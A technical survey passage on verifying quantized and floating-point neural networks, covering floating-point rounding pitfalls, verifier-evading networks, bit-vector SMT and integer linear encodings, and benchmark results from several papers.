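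For a network that sums in floating point, the definition must also specify the precision and the order of the additions. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) illustrates this with the numbers 1, 1 and $2^{53}$. Just above $2^{53}$, 64-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so $2^{53}+1$ falls halfway between two of them and rounds to $2^{53}$.

| Order of addition | 64-bit result | Bounds from interval analysis |
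|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53} + 1) + 1$ | $2^{53}$ | $2^{53}$ to $2^{53}+4$ |
| $(1 + 1) + 2^{53}$ | $2^{53}+2$ | exactly $2^{53}+2$ |

Interval analysis rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so its bounds account for rounding error when the device adds numbers in the same order as the verifier. But if the verifier adds the two ones first and the device adds them last, the device's result lies outside the verified bounds.

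In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used errors of this kind to attack trained networks. They took images on which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had proved robustness, and dimmed each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake, and added random perturbations of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to try to flip the classification. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of two datasets on five of PyTorch's convolution routines. The Winograd routine, which is faster but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82. Part of the error came from the verifier's own arithmetic. Because the dimming made every image barely robust, 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary images.

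*No Soundness in the Real World* constructs networks whose behavior depends on the machine they run on. One neuron in such a network computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This result controls whether the rest of the network shifts every class score by one position. The paper reports that a digit classifier built this way was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other.

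Other switches depend on the order of summation. With one of them, the network's accuracy in PyTorch on the same graphics processor was 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of 10, because the batch size changes the order in which the processor adds (this also happens with language models). The study ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks. All ten missed the precision switch and the hardest of the three order switches, and reported roughly the robustness of the original classifier. That hardest switch was never triggered in the eight environments tested, but a verifier that is said to cover every order should still have found it. Such switches are also easy to spot because their weights are very large, though an attacker could spread those weights over several layers.

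Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives a better idea of the danger for ordinary networks. The certifier under test is formally verified and computes in exact arithmetic, but it assumes that the network also computes in exact arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search at the usual perturbation sizes found no certified test image that 32-bit rounding made vulnerable. False certificates did exist for perturbations below about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and canceled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates. Floating-point rounding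 therefore seems to be a minor risk for an honestly trained network but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier.

A proof can still be sound if it states the arithmetic it assumes. Murray bounds how much rounding can change the outputs, assuming arithmetic that rounds to nearest with ties to even and uses gradual underflow instead of replacing very small numbers with zero. Interval analysis is also sound for a device that adds numbers in a known, fixed order, if the analysis uses the same order and precision. In February 2026, Szász announced two new verifiers for devices whose order of additions varies, but had not yet published them.

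Jia and Rinard suggest using quantization to remove floating-point error. If all activations are multiples of $s_0$ and all weights are multiples of $s_1$, every exact sum of products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If the floating-point error is at most $E$ and $s_0 s_1 > 2E$, the computed sum is within $s_0 s_1/2$ of the exact sum, so rounding it to the nearest multiple of $s_0 s_1$ gives the exact sum.

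### Verifying the program itself

One can verify the source code that performs the arithmetic instead of describing the arithmetic in a separate model. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that exchange formats such as ONNX, which engineers usually use to pass networks between tools, do not contain enough implementation detail for this kind of verification. A C program contains most of that detail.

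QNNVerifier converts a network to C. The user adds an "assume" statement for the permitted inputs and an "assert" statement for the required output. Another tool, Frama-C, computes an interval for every neuron, and QNNVerifier writes these intervals into the program as further assumptions to shorten the search. ESBMC, a model checker, then translates the program into a formula, and an SMT solver searches for a counterexample.

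The proof covers the generated program, so it applies only to a device that runs the same operations. Song and colleagues require one precision for the whole network, which seems to exclude the usual combination of 8-bit weights and 32-bit accumulators. They also replace activation functions such as the sigmoid with lookup tables, which are accurate to 0.002 for the functions supplied with the tool. If the device computes the sigmoid another way, the proof is no longer bit-precise. Even with identical source code, a compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

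Moving the numbers from one program to another can also introduce errors. Chernobrovkin and colleagues study graph neural networks, which combine each node's data with sums over its neighbors and over the whole graph. To verify one, they unpacked the 8-bit weights from PyTorch's internal storage and rewrote the computation in C for ESBMC. PyTorch stores a weight matrix with one row per output, but their C code expects one row per input, so they had to transpose every matrix. In a network with as many hidden values as input features, these matrices are square, so if a transposition were forgotten, ESBMC would verify a different network without any error message.

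They also had to decide whether to quantize the bias, and chose to divide it by the scale of the weights and round the result. Their PyTorch model uses dynamic quantization, which chooses the scale of the activations separately for each input. The C version takes whole numbers as inputs and quantizes only the weights, so it seems to omit that step. If so, the network that ESBMC checked has the same weights as the PyTorch model but slightly different arithmetic. Even for a tiny network with one layer and two hidden values, ESBMC took 17 seconds on graphs with one node and 90 minutes on graphs with two.

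Floating-point programs are also hard for these tools. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the activation function $x/(|x|+1)$. It never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating point the input 15 gives 0.9375, while the third 32-bit value above 15, about 15.000003, gives 0.93749994. They tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs of this kind, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, whose correct verdicts they already knew. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest.

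## Encoding the network as a bit-vector formula

ESBMC derives its formula from a C program, so the program's layout determines the formula's. With a written definition of the arithmetic, one can instead write the formula directly and choose the width of every number and the order of every sum, both of which affect solving time. Giacobbe and colleagues introduced this encoding for networks quantized to more than one bit. Addition and multiplication in the bit-vector formulas wrap around on overflow.

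### From one neuron to the full query

The encoding gives each neuron three variables. For integer weights $w_j$, inputs $x_j$, a bias $b$, $F$ fractional bits and a largest output $M$, they are

$$s = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad t = b + \mathrm{ashr}(s, F), \qquad y = \mathrm{ite}(t < 0,\ 0,\ \mathrm{ite}(t \ge M,\ M,\ t)).$$

Here ashr is the arithmetic right shift, and $\mathrm{ite}(c, a, b)$ means "if $c$ then $a$, else $b$". The two nested conditions are the clamp. The neuron with weights 9 and −20, no bias and 4 fractional bits gives:

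| Step | Inputs 10 and 2 | Inputs 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum $s$ | 50 | −182 |
| Shift right by 4 bits, add the bias | 3 | −12 |
| Clamp to 0–63 | 3 | 0 |

The right shift rounds down. To model a device that rounds to nearest, with ties rounded up, the formula adds $2^{F-1}$ (here 8) to the sum before shifting. With inputs 10 and 3, the sum is 30. Shifting 30 by 4 bits gives 1, but adding 8 first gives 2. The formula can also encode rescaling by a general factor, as in TensorFlow Lite, but this requires a 64-bit product for every neuron.

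The full query joins the equations for all neurons with the input condition and the negated output condition. For local robustness, the negated output condition is that some wrong class $j$ scores higher than the right class $c$:

$$\bigvee_{j \ne c} z_j > z_c.$$

This negates the condition that Giacobbe and colleagues use, and it counts a tie as a correct answer. If the device chooses the first of the tied classes, the comparison must be $z_j \ge z_c$ for every class before $c$.

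Wraparound can also make the input condition unsatisfiable. Suppose a pixel is 0 and may change by 1. Subtracting 1 in 8-bit arithmetic gives a lower bound of 255, while the upper bound is 1. No pixel satisfies both, so the solver finds no counterexample and reports a proof about an empty set of inputs. Computing the bounds beforehand and limiting them to 0–255 is safer. Running the query once without the output condition is a quick test, because the solver should then find a solution.

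### Why long sums are expensive

SMT solvers usually decide such formulas by bit-blasting, which replaces every bit with a Boolean variable and every operation with a logic circuit. The solver then translates the circuits into clauses, each requiring at least one of a few variables or negated variables to be true, and passes the clauses to a SAT solver.

A shift by a fixed amount adds no clauses because it only relabels bits. An addition needs a one-bit adder for every position. Each adder takes two bits and a carry, produces a sum bit and a new carry, and needs 14 clauses in the usual translation. Multiplying two unknown 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products and dozens of adders. Multiplying by a known weight takes fewer clauses, since the solver can add shifted copies of the input. For example, $9x$ is $x$ plus $x$ shifted left by 3.

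To rule out overflow, Henzinger and colleagues allow $2k + \log_2 n + 1$ bits for a sum of $n$ products of $k$-bit numbers. For 784 inputs of 8 bits, that is 16 + 10 + 1 = 27 bits, one more than necessary. A first hidden layer of 64 neurons has 64 × 783 additions, which at 27 bits each need about 1.35 million one-bit adders and 19 million clauses, not counting the multiplications and before the solver simplifies the formula.

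The difficulty of solving the formula depends on the kind of circuit as well as its size. Once one input of an AND gate is set to false, the solver can set the output to false. A sum bit, however, changes whenever any one of its three inputs changes, so the solver can't determine it until all three are set. Long sums therefore allow few early deductions, and the solver has to try many combinations. Zohar, Irfan and colleagues note in *Bit-precise Reasoning via Int-Blasting* (2022) that bit-blasting has trouble even at ordinary widths such as 32 bits when a formula contains multiplication or division.

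### Balanced sums

A device usually adds products one at a time to a single accumulator. Copying this order gives a chain such as $((a+b)+c)+d$, in which the first of 784 products passes through 783 additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum in half repeatedly, as in $(a+b)+(c+d)$, which takes the same number of additions in total but passes each product through at most 10.

The balanced layout changes the order of additions, so it is bit-precise only for integer sums that cannot overflow or that wrap around on overflow, not for saturating or floating-point sums.

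Giacobbe and colleagues tested both layouts on their 890-neuron digit classifier, with a limit of 16 hours per image. These are the median times for the solver Boolector:

| Bits | Chain | Balanced sum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min |
| 7 | Timed out | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | Timed out | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | Timed out | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | Timed out | 8 h 58 min |

At 6 bits, the solver was 11 times as fast with the balanced layout as with the chain, and above 6 bits it did not finish on any image with the chain. Giacobbe and colleagues report this but do not explain it. A likely reason is that in the balanced layout, a decision about one pixel reaches the final sum after a few additions instead of several hundred.

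Three other solvers failed on the 6-bit network with either layout. Z3 and Yices2 ran out of time, and CVC4 ran out of memory, so the method depended heavily on one solver.

The largest network in the study was a convolutional classifier with 2,238 neurons and an accuracy of 98.56%. At 6 bits, Boolector proved robustness for 99% of the tested images, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, Boolector timed out on every image. Reluplex could not verify the real-valued version either, because it became numerically unstable.

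### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger and colleagues simplify the formula before passing it to the solver. They first run an interval analysis, which gives a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for every value in the network. Then they apply three reductions.

**Dead branches.** The clamp has three possible outcomes, and the interval often excludes one or two of them. With a largest output of $M$, the cases are:

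| Interval before the clamp | What remains of the clamp |
|---|---|
| $u \le 0$ | The constant 0 |
| $l \ge M$ | The constant $M$ |
| $l \ge 0$ and $u \le M$ | The value itself |
| $l < 0 < u \le M$ | Only the lower limit |
| $0 \le l < M < u$ | Only the upper limit |
| Anything else | The full clamp |

The paper prints the condition for the third case as $u \ge 0$ and $l \le M$, which seems to have the two bounds swapped. Implementing it as printed would remove the clamp from neurons that need it.

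**Minimal widths.** A sum between $l$ and $u$ needs only

$$1 + \log_2(\max(|l|, |u|) + 1)$$

bits, rounded up. If the inputs of the worked neuron may each vary by 1 around 10 and 2, its sum lies between 21 and 79 and fits in 8 bits. The general formula would reserve 14 bits for two products of 6-bit numbers. After the shift, the value lies between 1 and 4, so the clamp disappears too.

The encoding reuses multiplications where it can. Each neuron's output goes to many neurons in the next layer, and each connection has its own weight. If the formula already contains $3x$, shifting it left by one bit gives $6x$. The procedure goes through a neuron's outgoing weights in order of absolute value. It adds a new multiplication unless the weight is 0 or 1, or equals an earlier weight, the negative of an earlier weight, or an earlier weight times a power of two. Low precision makes such matches common.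 If 8-bit weights were spread evenly over their range, two of them would be equal with a probability of 0.4%, compared with about 0.00000004% for floating-point weights.

The main test used a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters and the same layer sizes as the 890-neuron network. The baseline was the balanced encoding from 2020. Boolector passes its clauses to a separate SAT solver. The baseline was run with two such solvers, Lingeling and the newer CaDiCaL, and the reduced encoding was run with CaDiCaL.

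| Permitted change per pixel | Images checked | Baseline with Lingeling | Baseline with CaDiCaL | With the reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The last three columns count the images on which the solver reached a verdict. The median time was 8,803 seconds with Lingeling, 2,798 with CaDiCaL and 5 with CaDiCaL plus the reductions. Henzinger and colleagues describe the speedup as more than three orders of magnitude, which is true relative to Lingeling. Relative to CaDiCaL without the reductions, the factor is about 560. Both ratios probably understate the gain, because the medians cover only solved images and the reduced encoding solved many harder ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the reductions raised the number of images solved with CaDiCaL from 52 to 194 out of 264.

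Almost all of the gain comes from one reduction. Henzinger and colleagues repeated the digit test with one component switched off at a time:

| Configuration | Images solved | Total time on solved images |
|---|---|---|
| All reductions | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Without reused multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| Without minimal widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |
| Without dead-branch removal | 88 | 83.2 h |

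The CaDiCaL baseline, which has none of the reductions, solved 115 images in total. The version with minimal widths and reused multiplications but no dead-branch removal solved only 88, so those two reductions seem to have hurt performance. Henzinger and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Boolector first tries a fast local search and bit-blasts only if that fails. The two reductions simplify the clauses but tie more variables together, which probably hampers the local search. A solver that works differently might benefit more from them. Someone building such a verifier should start with interval analysis and dead-branch removal, and test the other two reductions before keeping them.

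Sena and colleagues also use interval analysis to help the solver, but they apply it to C programs. They tested their method on 52 cases, and most runs on small to medium-sized networks took minutes.

### Avoiding multiplication altogether

Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó (2023), in *Formal verification for quantized neural networks*, remove the multiplications by restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1. A neuron's output can still take several values, which in their 2-bit setting are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Four Boolean variables represent the output, one for each threshold it may exceed. An output of 0.5 exceeds three of the four thresholds, so three variables are true.

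A weighted sum then becomes a count of true variables, with each variable negated if its weight is −1. A neuron's output exceeds a given threshold when at least (or at most) a certain number of these variables are true, and some SAT solvers handle this kind of constraint directly.

The encoding was tested on a digit classifier with layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons and 91% accuracy. The test used 20 correctly classified images, three perturbation sizes and a 20-minute limit on a laptop processor. The best solver, MiniCARD, found an attack in 59 of the 60 cases and timed out on the other. This shows that a solver can find attacks quickly with this encoding. It gives no evidence about proving robustness, which is usually harder because the solver has to rule out every permitted input as an attack.

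### A theory of fixed-point numbers

A bit-vector formula does not mark which bits are fractional, so whoever writes the formula has to insert each shift and widen each number by hand. A mistake can produce a well-formed formula that describes a different network. *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) defines a theory in which fixed-point numbers have their own type. The type specifies the total number of bits, the number of fractional bits and whether the number is signed. Every operation that can overflow takes an argument that selects saturation or wraparound, and multiplication and division take another that sets the rounding direction.

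The theory also requires rounding before overflow handling. For example, an unsigned format with 3 bits, 2 of them fractional, can represent numbers up to 7/4. If an exact result is 7.5/4, rounding up gives 8/4, which then wraps around to 0. In the opposite order, 7.5/4 would pass the overflow step unchanged and then round up to 8/4, which the format can't represent.

Baranowski and colleagues solve formulas in this theory by translating them into either bit-vectors or real arithmetic. They compared the two translations on 218 problems adapted from a solver competition, each with four combinations of rounding and overflow. The solvers usually did better with bit-vectors. Wraparound adds almost no work to the bit-vector version, because the translation just keeps the lowest bits. The real-arithmetic version did particularly badly with wraparound and better with saturation.

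A dedicated theory thus gives no speedup by itself, because it relies on the same underlying solvers. It does give each problem an exact, shared meaning, so users can run different tools on the same file and compare the answers. It also makes mistakes in the shifts less likely. However, the theory can round only up or down, so the user must still encode rounding to nearest by hand for devices that use it. It also requires both factors and their product to have the same format, so the formula rounds every product before adding it unless the user first converts the inputs to a wider format. A device with a wide accumulator does not round each product before adding it.

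Baranowski and colleagues tried the theory on two very small networks that use 8-bit numbers with 4 fractional bits. One has layers of 4, 8 and 1 neurons and balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the possible cart positions and pole angles into 64 tiles and checked for each tile whether the network could ever steer left and whether it could ever steer right. Its decision depended mainly on the angle. Beyond a certain angle in either direction, the solver proved that the network always steers the same way. The two threshold angles were not symmetric, although the task is. The other network predicts mathematics scores, like the one in the study of twin students. Changing only a student's gender could move the prediction by 11.5 points but never by 11.75.

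### Newer solvers

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the MNIST queries with Bitwuzla, the successor to Boolector. The nearest result is in *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), which uses the 2020 encoding and Bitwuzla to verify hardware designs, including a buffer controller that must report a full buffer infinitely often and an empty one infinitely often.

Their method trains a small network to assign a number to every state of the circuit. The number must never rise, and it must fall whenever the circuit is in a state that counts toward a violation. Since it can't fall forever, such states can occur only finitely often, which proves the property. Training uses simulated runs, so the solver must then check both conditions for every possible step of the circuit. The circuit is already a bit-vector formula. Quantizing the network lets it be written as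 one too, which avoids mixing bit-vectors with real numbers, a combination that solvers handle less well.

The networks have hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons. With a five-hour limit, the method completed 180 of 194 tasks, compared with 156 for the best commercial tool and 117 for the best academic one. Even with such small networks, solving usually took longer than training.

Negative numbers slowed Bitwuzla down considerably, so Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues rewrote the sums. They add up the terms with positive weights and those with negative weights separately, and subtract once at the end. They also replace each multiplication with shifts and additions. For the worked neuron, $9x_1 - 20x_2$ becomes

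$$\bigl(x_1 + (x_1 \ll 3)\bigr) - \bigl((x_2 \ll 2) + (x_2 \ll 4)\bigr),$$

where $\ll$ is a left shift. They report that splitting the sums sped up the checks, but give no separate figures for either change.

Bit-vector solvers have since improved in ways that might help with networks. Bit-blasting remains Bitwuzla's main method for bit-vectors, according to Niemetz and Preiner (2026) in *Bit-Precise Interpolation in Bitwuzla*. *Scalable Bit-Blasting with Abstractions* (2024) extends Bitwuzla to start with a rough description of an arithmetic operation and add detail only when a candidate solution is wrong. It is unclear how much this would help here, because multiplication by a fixed weight is already fairly simple and much of the difficulty lies in the long sums. Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner (2026) spread the SAT solving over many machines in *Massively Parallel Bit-Precise Verification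 with Bitwuzla and Mallob*. The published times for digit classifiers come from solvers of 2020 and 2021, so current solvers would probably be faster, but no one has measured by how much.

### When to choose bit-vectors

Integer linear programs have since handled larger problems than bit-vector formulas for plain local robustness, but bit-vectors are the better choice when the property or the surrounding system involves individual bits, shifts or overflow.

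Overflow is the simplest case. To find out whether a 16-bit accumulator is safe, one can compute the sum in 27 bits, sign-extend its lowest 16 bits to 27 bits, and use the solver to check whether the two values can differ for any permitted input. If they can't, the smaller register gives the right total. This check is enough for a register that wraps around. For a saturating register, the query has to compare every partial sum in the order the device computes them, which rules out the balanced layout.

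Other properties concern the bits of an output, for example that a network which sends an 8-bit command to a motor never sets two particular bits at once. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* uses a logic that can state such properties, though Henzinger and colleagues prove that allowing it makes verification PSPACE-hard. A memory fault that flips one bit of a stored weight is also easy to encode, as an exclusive-or of the weight with a number that has a single 1 in binary. But if the formula doesn't specify which bit flips, the weight is no longer a constant, and the solver needs a full multiplier for it.

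## Encoding the network as integer linear constraints

An integer linear program consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some or all variables must be whole numbers. A weighted sum fits this form directly because the weights are constants, but rounding and clamping need extra variables.

### Rounding with an integer variable

If two points satisfy a set of linear constraints on real variables, so does the point halfway between them. Rounding breaks this rule: it takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, but it does not take 0.5 to 0.5. Real variables alone therefore can't describe it. With an integer variable $y$ for the rounded value of $z$, two inequalities are enough:

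$$y - 0.5 \le z < y + 0.5.$$

For the hidden neuron with weights 9 and −20 and inputs 10 and 2, $z$ is 50/16 = 3.125, and 3 is the only integer that satisfies the constraint. The strict inequality on the right makes ties round up.

Optimizers don't accept strict inequalities, so the verifier replaces $z < y + 0.5$ with $z + \varepsilon \le y + 0.5$. Sums divided by 16 come in steps of 1/16, so any positive $\varepsilon$ below 1/16 makes the two inequalities equivalent. It must also be larger than the optimizer's numerical tolerance, the small amount by which a solution may violate a constraint.

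Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, model a device that rounds down after shifting by $F$ bits. Their constraints are

$$z - \delta \le y \le z, \qquad 1 - 2^{-F} \le \delta < 1.$$

Shifting 55 right by 2 bits divides it by 4, giving 13.75 before rounding down. With $\delta = 0.75$, $y$ must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it is 13. With a smaller $\delta$, no integer fits, and the program has no solution for that input. The verifier treats "no solution" as a proof, so it would miss an attack that produces such a value. For $B$-bit numbers, Mistry and colleagues recommend $\delta = 1 - 2^{-2B}$, which works for every shift in the network.

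### Clamping with a large constant

The lower end of the clamp, $y = \max(0, x)$, needs a yes-or-no variable $b$, which can only be 0 or 1, and a constant $M$ larger than any value that can occur:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le M b, \qquad y \le x + M(1-b).$$

If $b = 1$, the last inequality becomes $y \le x$, so $y$ equals $x$. If $b = 0$, the third becomes $y \le 0$, so $y$ is 0. With inputs 2 and 10, the example neuron has $x = -11$. Setting $b = 1$ would require $y$ to be both at most −11 and at least 0, which is impossible, so the only solution is $b = 0$ and $y = 0$. The upper end of the clamp works the same way.

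If $M$ is too small, the constraints exclude values that the network can produce, and if it is too large, the search slows down. The optimizer first lets $b$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. If the solution contains a fractional $b$, the optimizer splits the problem into one branch with $b = 0$ and one with $b = 1$, and discards any branch whose linear program has no solution. This procedure, called branch and bound, works well only if the linear program closely approximates the integer problem.

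Suppose $x = 0$, so the true output is 0. With $M = 1000$, setting $b = 0.5$ allows $y$ to be as large as 500. If $x$ is known to lie between −4 and 8, the verifier can use 8 for $M$ in the third inequality and 4 in the fourth, which limits $y$ to 8/3. The point (0, 8/3) lies on the line from (−4, 0) to (8, 8). Verifiers for real-valued networks use the same line to enclose a ReLU, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains.

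Gurobi, the commercial optimizer used by all three tools described below, also accepts indicator constraints such as "if $b = 1$, then $y = x$". With these, the user does not have to choose $M$.

### One variable per output value

Zhang and colleagues handle rounding and clamping in a single step. Their tool QVIP gives each neuron one yes-or-no variable for every value it can output, which makes 64 variables at 6 bits and 256 at 8. For outputs from 0 to 63, the constraints are

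$$v_0 + v_1 + \dots + v_{63} = 1, \qquad y = 0v_0 + 1v_1 + \dots + 63v_{63},$$
$$z < 0.5v_0 + 1.5v_1 + \dots + 62.5v_{62} + Mv_{63},$$
$$z \ge -Mv_0 + 0.5v_1 + 1.5v_2 + \dots + 62.5v_{63}.$$

Exactly one variable is 1, and its index is the output. The two inequalities force $z$ into the interval that rounds to this output. In the small network with inputs 10 and 2, the hidden layer gives:

| Sum | $z$ | Variable that equals 1 | Interval for $z$ | Output |
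|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9x_1 - 20x_2$ | 50/16 = 3.125 | $v_3$ | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3 |
| $24x_1 + 17x_2$ | 274/16 = 17.125 | $v_{17}$ | 16.5 to 17.5 | 17 |

The output neurons compute $(12 \cdot 3 + 5 \cdot 17)/16 = 7.56$ and $(13 \cdot 3 + 7 \cdot 17)/16 = 9.88$, which round to 8 and 10. (The published constraint has a coefficient of 10 instead of 5. That would give 13, while the paper's stated output is 8, and the real-valued output of 0.499 also fits only 5.)

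To require a wrong answer, the encoding adds a binary variable for each wrong class. The variable is 1 when that class beats the right one, and at least one must be 1. Here the right class is the second, so the first class beats it by scoring at least as high.

Most of QVIP's variables turn out to be unnecessary. Substituting the two equations into the inequalities gives

$$y - 0.5 - (M - 0.5)v_0 \ \le\ z\ <\ y + 0.5 + (M - 63.5)v_{63}.$$

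This is the rounding rule above, relaxed at the two ends of the range. The 62 variables in between no longer appear, so an integer $y$ and two binary variables would be enough to describe the same neuron. This would require constraints that allow $v_0 = 1$ only when $y = 0$ and $v_{63} = 1$ only when $y = 63$.

Huang and colleagues made a similar criticism of QVIP and designed their tool, EQV, to avoid the redundant variables. EQV uses one integer variable for the rounded sum and a fixed number of binary variables for the clamp, regardless of bit width.

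| | Mistry and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (QVIP) | Huang and colleagues (EQV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Fixed-point, format can vary by neuron | Fixed-point, format can vary by layer | PyTorch scales and zero points |
| Rounding | Down | Nearest, ties up | Nearest, ties up |
| Yes-or-no variables per hidden neuron | 6, or 3 with indicator constraints | 64 at 6 bits, 256 at 8 bits | 4 if clamp and ReLU are fused, otherwise 6 |
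| Work before the exact solver | None | Interval analysis | Gradient search, bound propagation |

The 4 variables in EQV form two pairs that each sum to 1, so only 2 are independent. When PyTorch fuses the ReLU with the clamp, EQV does the same by raising the clamp's lower bound to the zero point.

Mistry and colleagues let each neuron have its own fixed-point format. Before adding numbers in different formats, their encoding rounds them all to the fewest fractional bits that any of them has, which loses information. In their example, an input of 3.473 becomes 111/32 (about 3.469) with 5 fractional bits, and then 13/4 (3.25) with 2. Their encoding saturates on overflow because wraparound is hard to express with linear constraints.

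Anyone reimplementing this encoding should check the clamp limits, because the general formula gives −128 and 127 for 8 bits, but the worked examples use −256 and 255, which would take 9 bits. The examples also turn a bias of −21.76 into −21, although rounding down gives −22. The final result happens to be the same either way.

### Bounds before solving

QVIP first runs an interval analysis and creates variables only for outputs that can occur. If each input of the small network may change by up to 4, the inputs range from 6 to 14 and from 0 to 6. The first hidden neuron can output 0 to 8 and the second 9 to 27, so they need 9 and 19 variables instead of 64 each. With the coefficient of 5, the output neurons range from 3 to 14 and from 4 to 18. The whole network needs 55 of these variables instead of 256.

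These intervals overlap, so they do not prove that the second class always wins. The exact constraints do. If the hidden outputs are $h_1$ and $h_2$, the two scores before rounding differ by

$$\frac{13h_1 + 7h_2}{16} - \frac{12h_1 + 5h_2}{16} = \frac{h_1 + 2h_2}{16} \ge \frac{18}{16},$$

because $h_2$ is at least 9. Two numbers that differ by more than 1 cannot round to the same integer, so the second class wins for every permitted input. Interval analysis misses this because it does not track that both scores depend on the same hidden neurons.

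Two of QVIP's published formulas for pixel bounds are too restrictive, and either could cause the verifier to miss an attack. For regions defined by Euclidean distance with radius $r$, the formula lets each pixel change by only $\sqrt{r}$, rounded down. When $r = 4$, it allows a change of 2, but a single pixel should be able to change by 4. The formula for limiting the number of changed pixels excludes the brightest pixel value. The published experiments limit only the largest change of any pixel, so neither error affects their results.

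EQV works in three steps and starts with a gradient search for a counterexample. PyTorch provides no gradients for its quantized networks, and the true gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore build a floating-point copy of the network in which each rounding step computes

$$\mathrm{round}(x) + x - \mathrm{detach}(x).$$

The function detach returns $x$ unchanged but makes PyTorch treat it as a constant when computing gradients. The result is the rounded value, but its gradient is 1, as if there were no rounding. Deleting the rounding steps would also give usable gradients, but the values in the copy would drift from those in the quantized network layer by layer.

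If the search finds no counterexample, EQV computes bounds for every neuron with Marabou, a verifier for real-valued networks. Rounding widens each bound by up to 0.5. Marabou already handles ReLUs well, so EQV expresses the clamp with two of them, using for the upper end

$$\min(u, x) = u - \mathrm{ReLU}(u - x).$$

With $u = 255$, an input of 300 gives 255 and an input of 200 gives 200. If these bounds prove the property, EQV stops. Otherwise it passes them to Gurobi, where they fix some of the binary variables in advance. Interval bounds similarly remove branches from bit-vector formulas.

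### Results against bit-vector solvers

Zhang and colleagues compared QVIP with the bit-vector method of Henzinger and colleagues, including its reductions. All networks used 6 bits, and each pixel could change by 1 to 4. Both tools ran on a single thread with a two-hour limit per task.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Tasks | Solved with bit-vectors | Solved by QVIP | Speedup on tasks both solved |
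|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64 | 391 | 315 | 391 | 626 |
| MNIST, 100 | 393 | 108 | 366 | 122 |
| MNIST, 64 and 32 | 196 | 24 | 122 | 481 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 64 | 264 | 193 | 263 | 396 |

The speedups compare total times. On the first network, for example, the 315 shared tasks took the bit-vector solver about 2 hours 23 minutes and QVIP 14 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else terms in the bit-vector formula slow down its solver. Neither tool solved the one remaining Fashion-MNIST task within 24 hours. Adding a second hidden layer of only 32 neurons made the tasks much harder for QVIP, which solved 10 of 49 with a permitted change of 4.

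More bits do not necessarily make the integer program harder to solve. With 100 hidden neurons and a permitted change of 10, QVIP took an average of 0.79 seconds on the 8-bit tasks it solved. At 6 bits, most tasks timed out, and the solved ones took an average of 1,107 seconds. The 8-bit program has four times as many yes-or-no variables before interval analysis, but the 8-bit network is more robust. Queries are hardest near a network's robustness limit, and a change of 10 is probably still well below that limit at 8 bits. When the permitted change was 30, the 8-bit network became difficult too, and QVIP solved 62.1% of the tasks.

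Mistry and colleagues used Baranowski and colleagues' bit-vector translation as their main baseline. The networks were quantized to 8 bits, 4 of them fractional. The last three columns show how many queries each method left unsolved.

| Benchmark | Queries | Time limit | Integer program, 1 thread | Integer program, 8 threads | Bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 16 | 100 | 1 min | 0 | 0 | 100 |
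| MNIST, ten hidden layers of 10 | 100 | 1 h | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 | 100 | 1 h | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| Vehicle collision prediction | 500 | 1 h | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TwinStream | 81 | 2 h | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 1 h | 40 | 20 | 5 |

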